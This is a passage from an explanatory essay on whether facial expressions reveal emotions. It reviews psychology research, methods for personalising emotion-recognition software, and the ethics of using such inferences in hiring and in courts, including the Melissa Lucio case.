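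These figures also allow a rough estimate of how often people scowl when they are not angry, which most studies leave out. If the actors scowled in 30% of the 128 anger scenes, that makes about 38 scowls. The same number of scowls across the other 476 scenes is a rate of 8%. At these rates, if people are angry in 5% of moments, only about one scowl in six would occur during anger. The estimate has some basis in data, but actors' poses are a poor guide to daily life.

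Stronger emotions did not produce clearer expressions. When the researchers kept only the 444 most intense scenes, the actors' faces matched the predictions no better, and the average share of predicted expressions that appeared in scenes about other emotions rose from 58% to 77%. This may be partly because the intense scenes also tended to evoke more emotions at once.

The team then tested whether people interpret a face differently when they know the situation. One group of 842 people rated the faces alone, and another 845 rated each face together with its scene. The combined ratings correlated more strongly with ratings of the scene alone (typically 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (0.66). So people used the face but relied mostly on the scene. Anger was the only emotion for which the face contributed more.

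Some of the scenes contained words like "angry" or "amused", which gave the written version an advantage. The photographs also left out timing and movement, and both the actors and the raters were North American. Above all, nobody measured what the actors felt, so the study doesn't show how people look when they are actually angry. It is evidence that skilled performers who want an audience to understand them don't rely on one face per emotion.

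### The face people have in mind

Observers differ too. Binetti, Roubtsova and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic algorithms reveal profound individual differences in emotion recognition*, asked 336 people to create the face they associated with happiness, sadness, anger and fear. Few people can draw such a face, so participants developed one by repeated selection. In each round, they saw ten versions of a realistic computer-generated face, picked those that showed the emotion and marked the best one. The program kept the best face, mixed the features of the chosen ones, made some random changes and added a few new faces for variety. After about ten rounds, most people had a face they were satisfied with.

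Their faces differed considerably. When a statistical model sorted the finished faces into four clusters, it put 97% of the happy faces together and 82% of the angry ones, but only 63% of the fearful and 58% of the sad ones. It grouped 31% of the sad faces with the fearful ones. One person's idea of fear could be closer to their own idea of anger than to someone else's idea of fear.

Because the program makes random changes, two people with the same face in mind would still end up with slightly different results. Binetti and colleagues simulated this and found that 94% of the differences between people were larger than the average difference due to chance. (With chance alone, the figure would be somewhere around half.)

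These preferences had some effect on how people read other faces. Thirty-five participants labelled expressions that a different group had created. They made more mistakes when a face was very unlike their own version of that emotion. For less extreme differences, the study could not separate the effect of personal preference from a general difficulty with unusual faces.

*Expression perceptive fields explain individual differences in the recognition of facial emotions*, by Murray, Binetti and colleagues (2024), analysed the same data further. On the way to their favourite face for each emotion, people had selected an average of about 47 acceptable ones. The researchers treated these as points on a map of possible expressions and estimated, for each person, the regions, or perceptive fields, in which a face would count as angry, sad, happy or afraid. Some people had larger fields than others,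 meaning they accepted a wider range of faces. To predict how someone would label a new face, the researchers checked which of that person's four fields was densest at that face's position on the map.

Six to nine months after the first task, 35 of the participants labelled 160 new faces. Their own fields predicted their answers 45.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A randomly chosen stranger's fields predicted them 44.4% of the time. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it amounts to two or three faces out of 160.

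Murray and colleagues call the differences between people profound and see them as support for constructed emotion. The shapes and positions of the fields do differ a lot, but the differences hardly matter for predicting which of four words a person will choose. The choice of only four words may hide some differences, and the map kept only a third of the variation in the original faces. Still, anyone using this method to adapt a system to how each rater sees faces should expect a small gain.

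### Winners and losers

In everyday life, much of the context for a facial expression is visible, including the rest of the body. *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions, Discriminate Between Intense Positive and Negative Emotions* (Aviezer, Trope and Todorov, 2012) used photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. People could tell the winners from the losers when they saw only the body or the whole picture, but not when they saw only the face.

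The researchers then put winners' faces on losers' bodies and vice versa. The same face looked pleased on a winner's body and miserable on a loser's. People who saw the whole player had the impression that the face was positive or negative, although they could not tell this from the face alone.

This result is stronger evidence than the Serena Williams photograph because it covers many players and has a known outcome. It supports the view that extreme joy and extreme distress can look alike, and it fits the finding that actors' faces became less distinctive in intense scenes. But a decisive point in a professional match is an unusual moment, and people may still be able to tell a pleased face from a disappointed one in everyday life.

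The meaning of a milder expression can also change with context. Barrett cites earlier work by Aviezer's group on the wrinkled nose and scrunched eyes that theorists associate with disgust. On a body with clenched fists, the same face can express anger.

Context doesn't always change how people interpret an expression. In *Gaze allocation and evaluations of dynamic smiles following angry versus neutral expressions*, Chen (2026) showed people short films of a face that changed into a smile from either an angry or a neutral expression. Viewers looked longer at the eyes when the face started out angry, but their ratings of how sincere the smile was and how happy the person was did not detectably differ. People who spent longer looking at the mouth gave higher ratings for both. The films showed only a face, with no story to suggest why someone would hide their anger, so a richer situation might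 have produced a different result.

### Faces and voices in Namibia

If observers learn what expressions mean, people with little exposure to Western culture should sometimes interpret them differently. The psychologist Maria Gendron, working with Barrett and others, tested this in 2014 with the Himba, who herd cattle in north-western Namibia. Himba and American participants sorted 36 photographs of posed faces into piles by emotion, without being given any emotion words. The Americans' piles came fairly close to the expected categories. The Himba put the smiling faces together but mixed many of the others. They also tended to describe actions, such as laughing or looking at something, where Americans named a feeling.

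When the researchers supplied emotion words, both groups sorted the faces more as basic emotion theory predicts, although the Himba results remained different. The words themselves appear to have produced part of the predicted pattern. Van Heijst and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their review of Gendron's later research with hunter-gatherers. Barrett counts 11 papers since 2008 that used freer methods in small-scale societies and found considerable variation in how people interpret the supposedly universal faces.

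Crivelli and colleagues found a more specific disagreement in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, where people saw anger and threat in the wide eyes and gasping mouth that Westerners usually interpret as fear. This is hard to reconcile with basic emotion theory because the Trobrianders' interpretation was different, not just less consistent. It fits behavioural ecology particularly well, since a threat is a social move.

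Gendron's team also played the Himba recordings of Western voices making wordless sounds. Himba listeners did not give the expected emotion words when asked what the person was feeling, but they could usually tell whether the feeling was pleasant or unpleasant. When the researchers gave them an emotion and two sounds to choose from, they did better than chance only if one sound was pleasant and the other unpleasant. The European and Asian listeners in the study by Cordaro and colleagues did well without that contrast. The two studies differed in both people and task, so it is hard to know which explains the gap. Both Himba results suggest that people recognise valence across cultures better than they recognise specific emotions.

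Some sounds may have meanings that are shared more widely across cultures. Van Heijst and colleagues report that human laughter resembles that of great apes in form and function, which suggests that it originated long before human culture. They also found some resemblance in fear screams, but the human screams in those studies usually came from actors.

### What babies see at home

Barrett's theory depends on learning, so it matters what children have to learn from. The University of Kansas' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research* describes a study of infants aged 6 to 17 months, published in November 2026 by researchers led by Katie Hoemann and Jeffrey Girard. They searched hour-long recordings that families made at home each month for faces that matched the big smiles, scowls and frowns in psychologists' photographs.

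The babies in the home recordings rarely saw a full face. This is consistent with eye-tracking studies cited in *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science*, in which only 2% to 12% of young children's visual attention went to faces. When the babies did see a full face, exact matches were rare. Happiness was the most common, at 12% of the time a full face was in view.

Hoemann concludes that infants must also be learning about emotion from other things, such as words, gestures and touch. That is plausible, and the study is a good reason to stop testing babies only with exaggerated photographs, but it is weaker evidence about what expressions mean. A parent playing with a ten-month-old is probably not terrified or furious very often, so the babies would have seen few scowls and gasps even if every angry adult scowled and every frightened one gasped. Basic emotion theorists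 could also reply that an innate signal doesn't need much practice. The study also required an exact match to the standard face, which lowered the count further by excluding the variation these theorists expect.

### Are the two sides answering the same question?

Van Heijst and colleagues think much of the dispute between basic emotion theories and Barrett's theory is a misunderstanding. They use the biologist Niko Tinbergen's distinction between four questions about any trait: how it works, how it develops in an individual, what it is good for and how it evolved. They argue that basic emotion theories are mainly about how emotions evolved, while Barrett's theory is mainly about how they work in the brain.

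They also propose that the two theories explain different things. They define an emotion as a bodily response, triggered by an event, that helps an animal survive, and a feeling as the mind's representation of that response. Basic emotion theories would then explain emotions, and constructed emotion would explain feelings. To support the claim about basic emotion theories, they point out that great apes have counterparts of the human fear expression, smile and laughing face. But they found no clear facial counterparts for anger, surprise or sadness, so the evidence from apes covers only part of Ekman's list.

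Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) rejected the offer in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, saying that dividing emotion into objective bodily states and subjective feelings misrepresents their theory. They consider the two theories irreconcilable because the theories rest on different assumptions and need different methods to test them. The division doesn't fit Barrett's account, in which the same process that produces the feeling also prepares the body, so there is no separate bodily anger for the mind to represent afterwards.

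Even if van Heijst and colleagues are right, their solution does little to help someone building an emotion recogniser. The face would show a bodily response, but the system would still have to work out how the person experienced it, which is what the user wants to know in most applications.

The researcher Steven Byrnes makes a related proposal in *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*. Byrnes separates innate behaviours, such as laughing, vomiting and a genuine smile, from emotion concepts such as "anger". He thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem control the innate behaviours, while people learn emotion concepts during their lives and store them in the cortex. He draws an analogy with hands, since people everywhere have the same hand bones but do not divide the hand into the same named parts. Byrnes finds Barrett's emphasis on concepts annoying,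 much as he would an anatomy book that kept interrupting its chapter on bones to discuss the history of the word "hand".

According to Byrnes, each side has refuted an extreme position. He thinks Ekman mostly doesn't hold the one that Barrett attacks, but he is unsure whether Barrett holds the one that Ekman attacks. If Ekman wants to show that expressions are not purely social conventions, any result better than chance will do. If Barrett wants to show that emotions and expressions don't correspond perfectly, any result short of 100% will do. Real results fall in between, so both sides can declare victory. (Barrett replied that he had overstated the view she opposes, and that she rejects weaker versions of it too.)

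Their methods also favour their conclusions. Telling the Fore a story about anger and asking them to choose a face partly teaches them the category, so success can't show that they already had it. Asking people to sort photographs can miss a category they do have, because they may recognise an expression without thinking to sort by it. That objection is weaker for the Himba study, because Gendron's team asked participants to sort by emotion.

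Byrnes's distinction is useful, but the two parts are harder to separate in people than in his analogy. Learning a new word for a bone does not change the bone, but learning how one's family behaves at funerals may well change whether one cries, as Byrnes accepts. He also leaves open how far above chance and how far below 100% the correspondence is, which matters most for a recogniser. Barrett herself says the issue comes down to the amount of variation.

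On his own account, an innate expression would give an observer only limited information. If a stranger from a remote community vomits, a visitor learns something about the stranger's condition but not what caused it. Similarly, a genuine smile may be a response to the conversation or to a memory of something pleasant from last week.

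## The case for fitting the recogniser to the individual

A scowl can mean anger in one person and concentration in another, so many engineers want to adjust the recogniser to each user instead of averaging over everybody. *CLIP-AUTT* (Zeeshan, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raised eyebrow may go with pain in one person and with nothing in particular in another.

The case for personalisation depends on people differing from one another in their expressions and on each person being fairly consistent. A person's own data should then restore the meaning that averaging across people removed. There is already good evidence that people differ, since actors given similar scenes made different faces and viewers of the same clips reacted in very different ways. That evidence doesn't show that each person is consistent. If someone's expressions varied as much from month to month as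 they differed from other people's, training a recogniser on a year of that person's data would improve it very little.

*An Intelligent Decision Support System for Emotion Monitoring using Microscopic Fixational Dynamics* (Shen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites Barrett's theory of constructed emotion as a reason to personalise, and *MuMTAffect* (Seikavandi, Narcizo and colleagues, 2025) bases its network design on the theory. The argument for personalising assumes that people differ from one another and that each person is consistent. Barrett's theory supports only the first assumption, because it expects one person's instances of anger to vary too, so the evidence for consistency has to come from elsewhere.

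### How stable are facial habits?

The best-known evidence is more than twenty years old. Cohn, Schmidt and colleagues (2002), in *Individual differences in facial expression*, measured how often people showed positive expressions and which action units they used, then measured them again 4 to 12 months later. They used electrodes over the facial muscles, software that tracked points on the face, and human coders. Each person's habits were stable over that time, about as stable as the emotions they reported. (Ekman was one of the co-authors, so believing in universal expressions doesn't prevent anyone from taking individual differences seriously.)

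The habits were also distinctive. Cohn and colleagues could identify people from their facial behaviour alone about as often as FaceIt, a commercial face recognition program of the time, could. Face recognition has improved enormously since 2002, so the comparison is less impressive now, but it still means that people move their faces in recognisably personal ways.

*Dynamics of facial expression* (Schmidt and Cohn, 2001) examined 195 spontaneous smiles from 95 people. In a given person, the muscle that pulls up the corners of the lips was about as active in one session as in another a year later. People also had their own stable sets of movements that accompanied a smile.

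These studies show that expressive habits last, but a recogniser needs a stable relation between the face and the feeling. Someone who smiles a lot in two sessions a year apart may be prone to smiling, or may have been happy both times. Since reported emotion was about as stable as expression, the second explanation is hard to rule out. The results are therefore good evidence for correcting a recogniser for how much a person usually smiles or scowls, but weaker evidence that a particular smile keeps the same meaning.

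### The same scowl on two faces

Correcting for habit alone can make a big difference. Suppose two people, Nora and Emil, are each angry in 5% of their moments and scowl in 35% of those, as in the earlier example. Nora also scowls in half of her other moments, because she scowls at screens, menus and bright light. Emil scowls in 1% of his. Over 2,000 moments each, their scowls add up as follows.

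| | Nora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Scowls in 100 angry moments (35%) | 35 | 35 |
| Scowls in 1,900 other moments | 950 (50%) | 19 (1%) |
| All scowls | 985 | 54 |
| Probability that a scowl means anger | 35 ÷ 985 = 4% | 35 ÷ 54 = 65% |

A general-purpose recogniser that uses the same scowling rate for everyone, 10% of the moments when they aren't angry, would put the probability of anger at 16% for both Nora and Emil. That is four times the correct figure for Nora and a quarter of the correct figure for Emil. Nora's scowl is slight evidence against anger, because it lowers the probability from 5% to 4%.

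A system that knew these personal rates would still miss the 65 angry moments that Nora and Emil each have without scowling. It would also need to know the situation. In a quarrel, where they are angry half the time, the same rates give a 41% chance that Nora's scowl indicates anger and a 97% chance that Emil's does.

Some of these rates are easier to learn than others. People are rarely angry, so they scowl about as often overall as they do when they aren't angry. Nora scowls 49% of the time and Emil 2.7%. A camera could detect this difference in a day or two without asking either of them any questions.

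To find out how often Emil scowls when he is angry, we need to know when he is angry. If an app prompts him to report his mood at random moments, it will need about 200 answers to catch him angry ten times. Even then, an estimate that he scowls 35% of the time when angry would have a standard error of 15 percentage points. Few users would answer 200 questions for such an imprecise estimate. Most personalisation methods are designed to need fewer answers, or none.

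### Correcting for a person's usual face

The simplest method is the rescaling that Cowen and colleagues did country by country, applied to one person's ordinary recordings. With m as the person's average for a feature and s as the standard deviation, the system replaces each new measurement x with

z = (x − m) ÷ s

Suppose software scores how far the brows are lowered on a scale from 0 to 5. Nora's average is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and Emil's is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. In one frame Nora scores 2.4 and Emil 0.6. Nora is scowling harder, but her score is only 0.5 standard deviations above her average (z = 0.5), which is ordinary for her, while Emil's is 4 standard deviations above his (z = 4), which is very unusual for him.

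A more elaborate version lets a neural network learn what to subtract. *CMIS-Net* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to estimate a listener's agreement with a speaker from backchannels, the nods, smiles and murmurs of "uh-huh" that people make while someone else is talking. It is designed to correct for the fact that some people listen with a gentle smile and others with a blank face.

Their system first records how points on the listener's face move from one frame to the next. One part of the network turns several clips in which the listener is not responding into lists of numbers and averages them, which gives a description of that person's neutral behaviour. Another part encodes the clip of interest as a list v. A third part, which they call the translator, estimates how much of v comes from the person's neutral behaviour, and the system subtracts it:

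v′ = v − T(v)

The system corrects for how strongly each person responds in single frames, then for how often and in what rhythm they respond across whole sequences. Someone who nods all the time would have to nod more than they usually do before the system counted it as agreement.

However, subtraction can only correct for the amount of a movement. If Nora goes very still when she is angry, no adjustment to her brow score will make her anger look like Emil's. The method also depends on choosing neutral recordings, since a low mood during one would become part of the person's "usual" face.

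### Combining a few answers with everyone else's

A system needs labels from Nora to learn that a movement means something different in her than in other people. If it has only a few, it can combine them with what it has learned from other people's data, which statisticians call partial pooling.

Imagine an app that sometimes asks people how angry they are, on a scale from 0 to 10, just after they scowl. Across all users the average answer is 3. Individual users have their own averages, which vary around 3 with a variance of t². One user's answers also vary from scowl to scowl, with a variance of s². After n answers from a new user, the app's best estimate of that person's average is

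estimate = w × (average of the user's own answers) + (1 − w) × (average of all users)

where w = n ÷ (n + s²/t²)

The formula for w weights each average in proportion to the inverse of its error variance. The average of this user's n answers has an error variance of s²/n, because a few answers may happen to be unusual. The average of all users has an error variance of t², because this user may be unlike the others.

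Suppose s² is 4 and t² is 1, and the new user's answers average 5. With no answers, the app has to assume 3. With four answers, the weight is 4 ÷ (4 + 4), or 0.5, and the estimate is 4. With 16 answers that still average 5, the weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 4.6. The first four answers halve the uncertainty about this user's average, and another twelve reduce it to a fifth of its original level.

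The case for personalisation depends on the ratio s²/t². If users are nearly alike, with a t² of 0.1, 16 answers get a weight of only 0.29 and the app should mostly ignore them. If users differ a great deal and t² is 4, four answers get a weight of 0.8. Personalisation needs the fewest answers when people differ a lot from one another and each is consistent.

The differences also have to matter for the output, which they hardly did when Murray and colleagues predicted how people would label faces.

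The formula assumes that the answers are independent and that the person stays the same. Sixteen answers from one bad afternoon are much less informative than sixteen spread over two months, but a careless developer would weight them equally.

### One model with an output for each person

Neural networks can apply the same idea to thousands of numbers. The usual design has shared layers, which learn from everyone, followed by a small separate output for each user. The shared layers might learn to detect a lowered brow or a short night's sleep, and Nora's output learns what these imply for her. Engineers call this multitask learning because the network treats each person as a separate but related task.

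*Dynamic clustering via branched deep learning enhances personalization of stress prediction* describes CALM-NET, which predicts students' stress from their mobile phone data. One part of the network summarises the data for all students, and each student has a small two-layer network that turns the summary into a stress level. A variant instead has one small network for each group of similar students, so that each small network has more data to learn from.

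Two projects from 2017 and 2018 did much to popularise this approach. In one, *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement*, Rudovic, Lee and colleagues (2018) tried to estimate how autistic children were feeling during therapy with NAO, a small humanoid robot. Personalisation is promising here because autistic children express themselves in unusually diverse ways, which are hard for a general-purpose recogniser to interpret.

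The 35 children, 17 living in Japan and 18 in Serbia, were aged 3 to 13. Each had one session of about 25 minutes. Cameras and a microphone recorded the child's face, body and voice, and a wristband measured heart rate, skin conductance and temperature. In almost half the data at least one of these was missing, for instance because a child had turned away or refused to wear the wristband. Five trained experts watched the recordings and rated valence, arousal and engagement from −1 to +1.

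The team first trained one network on all the children. They then copied its layers into separate branches, first for the two countries, then for boys and girls within each country, and finally for each child. They trained each branch further on its own part of the data. Because each child's branch started from the group network, it didn't have to learn everything from one child. The network also received an expert's assessment of each child's autism.

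The personalised network agreed with the experts significantly better than the group network did on engagement for 31 of the 35 children, on valence for 24 and on arousal for 23. For 15 children, it was significantly better on all three. Results got worse for some children, including the only two girls in the Japanese group, whose branch had so little data that the network overfitted.

On average, the personalised network's agreement with the experts was 59%, while the experts' agreement with one another was 55.3%. Rudovic and colleagues rightly don't conclude from this that the network was better than a human expert. They compared the network with the average of the five ratings, which is steadier than any single expert's rating and therefore easier to agree with.

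The labels were the experts' perceptions, not the children's own reports. The team also trained and tested each child's branch on different parts of the same session. The results are good evidence that personal data helps within a single session. A therapist would also want to know whether the child's branch still works the following week, but the team couldn't check this with only one session per child.

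The other project dealt with mood. In *Personalized Multitask Learning for Predicting Tomorrow's Mood, Stress, and Health*, Taylor, Jaques and colleagues (2017) tried to predict how people would say they felt the next day. They used data from surveys, wearable sensors, phone logs and the weather, but no faces. They compared three ways of sharing information between people.

- A neural network had several shared layers and a separate final layer for each task, much like CALM-NET.
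- A kernel method measured how similar two days were in each type of data, such as phone use or weather. It learned how much each type should count for each task, and let the tasks inform one another's weights.
- A hierarchical Bayesian model assumed that the tasks' parameters came from a common distribution, much as in partial pooling. The distribution it used, a Dirichlet process, allows similar tasks to form clusters without anyone deciding in advance how many there should be.

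In *Kernel Methods*, on her website, Jaques says personalised models improve accuracy by 13% to 23% over one-size-fits-all models. In a companion paper, *Predicting Tomorrow’s Mood, Health, and Stress Level using Personalized Multitask Learning*, Jaques, Rudovic and colleagues (2017) treated each person as one task and predicted mood, stress and health on continuous scales. Both of their personalised models significantly outperformed the general versions.

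Later studies found similar gains. *Mood Prediction of Patients With Mood Disorders by Machine Learning* compared models trained on a patient's own data with models trained on other people's. The personal models predicted mood over the next three days more accurately in every comparison, by 23.8% on average. Using only the patient's own data means setting w to 1 in the pooling formula, which makes sense only when there is plenty of that data.

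These gains are large, but users can't tell from a percentage improvement how far off tomorrow's prediction will be. *Personalized Wellbeing Prediction using Behavioral, Physiological and Weather Data* reports prediction errors for college students who provided data every day for 30 or 90 days. The best personalised linear model missed the next day's mood by an average of 12.8 points on a 100-point scale, health by 11.9 and stress by 13.7.

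Predictions were more accurate for the students whose wellbeing fluctuated least, as one would expect if part of the benefit came from learning each student's usual level. A personalised model quickly learns that one student normally reports a mood of 80 and another 45, which a general model doesn't account for. Learning this is useful, but it isn't the same as predicting a bad day, so personalised models also need to be compared with each person's own average.

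A network with a separate output for each person has none for a new user. Rudovic and colleagues suggest adding a branch for each new child and reusing the rest of the network, but the branch still has to be trained on that child's data. Seikavandi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having their network predict personality as well as emotion from a person's gaze, pupils, facial movements and skin conductance. They hoped that learning to predict personality would help the network adjust its emotion predictions to the person.

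They trained the network first on personality alone, then on personality and emotion together, with about 30% of the weight on personality. They report that this improved emotion recognition, especially when one of the signals was missing. But the network predicted personality well only for people in its training data, and making it work for new people remains an open problem. With just 69 people in the dataset, it may have learned to identify each person and match them to their scores, which would fit the finding by Cohn and colleagues that facial behaviour identifies people.

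### Fine-tuning on a few labels

A developer can also train a general-purpose recogniser first, then fine-tune it for each new user. The user supplies a few labelled examples, and the developer continues training on those, usually in small steps and often only in the last layers. Larger changes could make the model overfit the examples and lose what it learned from other people's data. Partial pooling sets the balance between the user's data and everyone else's explicitly, while in fine-tuning it depends on how long the developer trains on the user's examples.

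Shen and colleagues added a calibration step of this kind to EmoGaze, a system that uses the cameras in a pair of smart glasses. Even when people look steadily at one point, their eyes make tiny jumps, drift slowly and tremble. EmoGaze measures these movements and infers an emotion from them. The team tested it on 60 volunteers by training on 59 and testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each volunteer. This shows how well the system works on a stranger. Calibration with a few of the person's own labelled examples then improved the results to an F1 score of 83.6%. (F1 combines the share of true cases that a system finds with the share of its detections that are correct.)

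Shen and colleagues chose eye movements partly because people can fake or suppress a facial expression but can't control these movements. If that is right, the method avoids one source of differences between people, their habits of hiding feelings, and leaves calibration to deal with the rest. But an involuntary signal can still have several causes. They note that the eyes' tiny jumps are also linked to mental effort, so a few labels collected while the wearer sits still may not be enough to tell stress from the effort of doing a difficult crossword.

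Users who label their own expressions can record what they felt, but each label interrupts them. Labels from an observer are affected by the observer's own habits. Chen, Alagapan and Pananjady (2026), in *Toward individual-level calibration in affect recognition with perceptual adjustment queries*, found that people differ a good deal in how much a face has to change before they notice. Their participants moved a slider through 100 frames in which a face gradually became happier or sadder, and stopped at the first frame that looked different from a reference face.

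The team then used each participant's own threshold to choose pairs of faces for a comparison task. Participants found these comparisons more equal in difficulty than those based on a single threshold for everyone. It may therefore be worth calibrating for differences among labellers as well as among the people they label. However, the study measured how difficult the comparisons felt and did not test whether calibrated observers label emotions better.

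### Adapting without any labels

The most convenient system would adjust to new users without any effort on their part. Engineers call this test-time adaptation, because the model changes while it is in use. Zeeshan and colleagues' CLIP-AUTT is a recent example.

Zeeshan and colleagues built their basic system, CLIP-AU, on CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents pictures and text as lists of numbers, so that a picture and a suitable caption get similar lists. They wrote 46 short phrases for visible movements, such as "inner eyebrows raised" and "jaw clenched". CLIP-AU calculates how well a video matches each phrase and passes the 46 results to a small classifier, which decides between two answers, such as pain and no pain. They trained the system on one set of people and tested it on videos of others.

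CLIP-AUTT adds an adaptation step for each new video. It slides a window of 16 frames along the video and asks the classifier for its probabilities in each position. It then calculates the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how undecided the classifier is:

h = −Σ p × log p

Entropy falls as one answer becomes more likely than the others. With two possible answers, it is 0.69 when the probabilities are 50% and 50%, and 0.20 when they are 95% and 5%. CLIP-AUTT keeps the window with the lowest entropy, on the assumption that the expression is clearest there. Over ten rounds, it then adjusts the numbers that represent the 46 phrases to lower the entropy further, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This moves phrases that support the favoured answer closer to the video and the others further away. The system discards these changes before starting the next video.

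This procedure doesn't check whether the model's predictions are correct. Lowering the entropy raises the model's confidence in whichever answer it already ranks highest. This can help if the initial prediction is usually correct and the system has picked a good window, but it will also raise the model's confidence in its wrong predictions.

The team tested it on ten new people from each of three datasets. BioVid shows people exposed to painful heat, StressID shows people doing tasks designed to cause stress, and BAH shows ambivalent or hesitant people filmed on their own devices. The table gives percentages. Balanced recall is the average of the success rates for the two possible answers, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50.

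| Dataset | Accuracy before adapting | Accuracy after | Balanced recall after | Lowest and highest accuracy for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioVid (pain) | 78.0 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 50.0 and 100 |
| StressID (stress) | 66.5 | 80.8 | 81.7 | 54.6 and 100 |
| BAH (ambivalence) | 68.3 | 69.8 | 50.2 | 54.1 and 88.4 |

On BioVid, choosing the best window accounted for 0.7 points of the gain when used alone, and adjusting the phrases for 2.0. The average hides very different results for different people. Two volunteers reached 100%, and another four scored over 90%. Two stayed at 50%, and their F1 scores of 33.3% are what a system would get by giving the same answer for every video. Six rival adaptation methods also scored 50% on these two. Perhaps their faces barely changed when the heat hurt, in which case there was nothing to adapt to. (The main paper lists results for seven of the ten volunteers.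 The three it leaves to the supplement have the three lowest scores.)

The gain on StressID is much larger, but the test was small. Ten participants did eleven tasks each, so one video changes a person's score by about nine percentage points, and the whole improvement comes to roughly 16 videos out of 110. Repeating the test with three different random starting points gave similar results, so a lucky run is unlikely, but another ten people might not benefit as much.

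On BAH, the adapted system didn't really recognise ambivalence. For one person, it reached 88.4% accuracy but only 50% balanced recall. Like the program that never outputs "angry", it was mostly giving the more common answer. Zeeshan and colleagues acknowledge that ambivalent expressions combine contradictory movements in ways that vary from person to person, and that the system may adapt too strongly to a passing movement in a short clip.

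Adaptation can also reduce accuracy. When the team replaced the 46 movement phrases with 46 general descriptions of neutral and emotional faces, accuracy on StressID fell by nearly 15% once the system started adapting. The movement phrases probably help because they give the system something specific to adjust, such as how much a clenched jaw counts.

The method that Zeeshan and colleagues call personalisation is closer to adapting to a video than to a person, because the system resets each time. It can't learn from Monday's recording that Nora's scowl is harmless and use this on Tuesday, though the reset also keeps a mistake on Monday from affecting Tuesday's result. A system that kept its changes could learn more about its user over time, but without labels it couldn't distinguish what it had learned about her from its guesses.

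## The case against inferring emotion in decisions about people

An employer who personalised an emotion recogniser to Nora might stop mistaking her concentration for anger. Some critics would still object to the system. They argue that inferences about emotion are too often inaccurate to justify a decision about someone's job, education or freedom. They also argue that such decisions would be wrong even if every inference were correct, because they expose feelings people have chosen to keep to themselves and pressure them to perform emotions.

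Personalising the system with a few months of recordings could make it more accurate about Nora, which would weaken the argument from error. But it would strengthen the other argument, because her employer would then own those recordings of her face and a model built to interpret it. According to Georgia Tech (2025), investment in emotion AI could rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $7 billion by 2029, with uses in recruitment, education and mental health care.

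### How sure does a decision-maker need to be?

An article from the American Civil Liberties Union, which the Association for Psychological Science excerpts, describes emotion-reading products as built on "intellectual quicksand". Whether an inference is good enough, though, depends on what someone plans to do with it. Suppose that acting on a correct inference brings a benefit B, acting on a wrong one does a harm H, and the inference has a probability p of being correct. Acting on it does more good than harm on average if

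p > H ÷ (H + B)

If a music app plays something calmer when it detects anger, a wrong guess does about as much harm as a right one does good, so anger needs to be just over 50% likely. If wrongly rejecting a job applicant as hostile does nine times as much harm as rightly rejecting one does good, the employer needs a probability of 90%. William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold of 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. In the earlier example, a scowl meant anger 16% of the time on an ordinary day and 78% of the time in a quarrel. Only the second figure is high enough for the music app, and neither is high enough for the employer or a court.

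In principle, a weak signal such as a scowl can improve a hiring decision without being enough to reject an applicant, provided the employer gives it a suitably small weight. But the employer would need to know how small that weight should be for this applicant in this interview. The employer also has to make a second inference, from anger in the interview to behaviour in the job, and an applicant may be angry because the interviewer kept her waiting for an hour.

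Human interviewers also misread faces, and banning software won't improve them, but their mistakes vary from one interviewer to another. Nora can apply elsewhere if an interviewer takes her scowl for hostility, and she may meet someone who doesn't. If twenty companies use the same recogniser, all twenty may reject her for the same reason.

The argument from error would no longer hold if recognisers became accurate enough for everyone they were used on. A critic who relies on it alone therefore has to accept that better test results could change the conclusion.

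### The Melissa Lucio case

People drew conclusions from faces and posture in court long before software could. Jurors judge from a defendant's face whether the person is guilty or remorseful (Northeastern Global News, *Northeastern University professor says we can’t gauge emotions from facial expressions alone*). In the Texas case of Melissa Lucio, a police officer made that kind of judgment for the jurors.

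In February 2007, paramedics found Lucio's two-year-old daughter, Mariah, unresponsive at the family's home. Lucio said Mariah fell down some stairs. Lucio's lawyers told the US Supreme Court that investigators questioned her for more than five hours that night (Ellis, Franco and colleagues, 2021, *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*). She repeatedly denied abusing Mariah. After about three hours, a Texas Ranger, Victor Escalon, joined the questioning, and she eventually accepted responsibility for Mariah's injuries, though not for hitting her on the head.

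At the trial, Escalon testified that Lucio's demeanour showed she was "hiding the truth". He relied on signs such as her lowered head and avoidance of eye contact, as InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026) also reports. Another officer said she had shown "no emotion" and had appeared "relieved". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, since relief is an emotion. The prosecutors returned to her demeanour in their closing argument. On 30 July 2008, the court sentenced her to death.

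Escalon inferred a state of mind from Lucio's posture, then inferred guilt from that state of mind. The first inference was doubtful because Lucio had just lost a child and had been awake for about fourteen hours before the interrogation started. The second would have been doubtful even if she did feel ashamed, because a mother may be ashamed of failing to protect her daughter from someone else or from a fall down the stairs.

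As with a scowl and anger, the posture is evidence of guilt only if guilty parents sit like that in an interrogation room more often than innocent ones. An officer can't learn this from experience unless he reliably finds out afterwards which suspects were innocent.

The defence wanted two experts, the social worker Norma Villanueva and a psychologist, Dr Pinkerman, to give the jury another explanation for Lucio's flat manner. Both linked it to a history of abuse by men. The trial judge let them testify about the sentence but not about guilt, ruling that Villanueva was not qualified to interpret body language and that Pinkerman's evidence was irrelevant at the guilt stage. The jurors therefore decided whether Lucio was guilty after hearing what her posture supposedly meant in people generally, without hearing how these experts interpreted it in her case.

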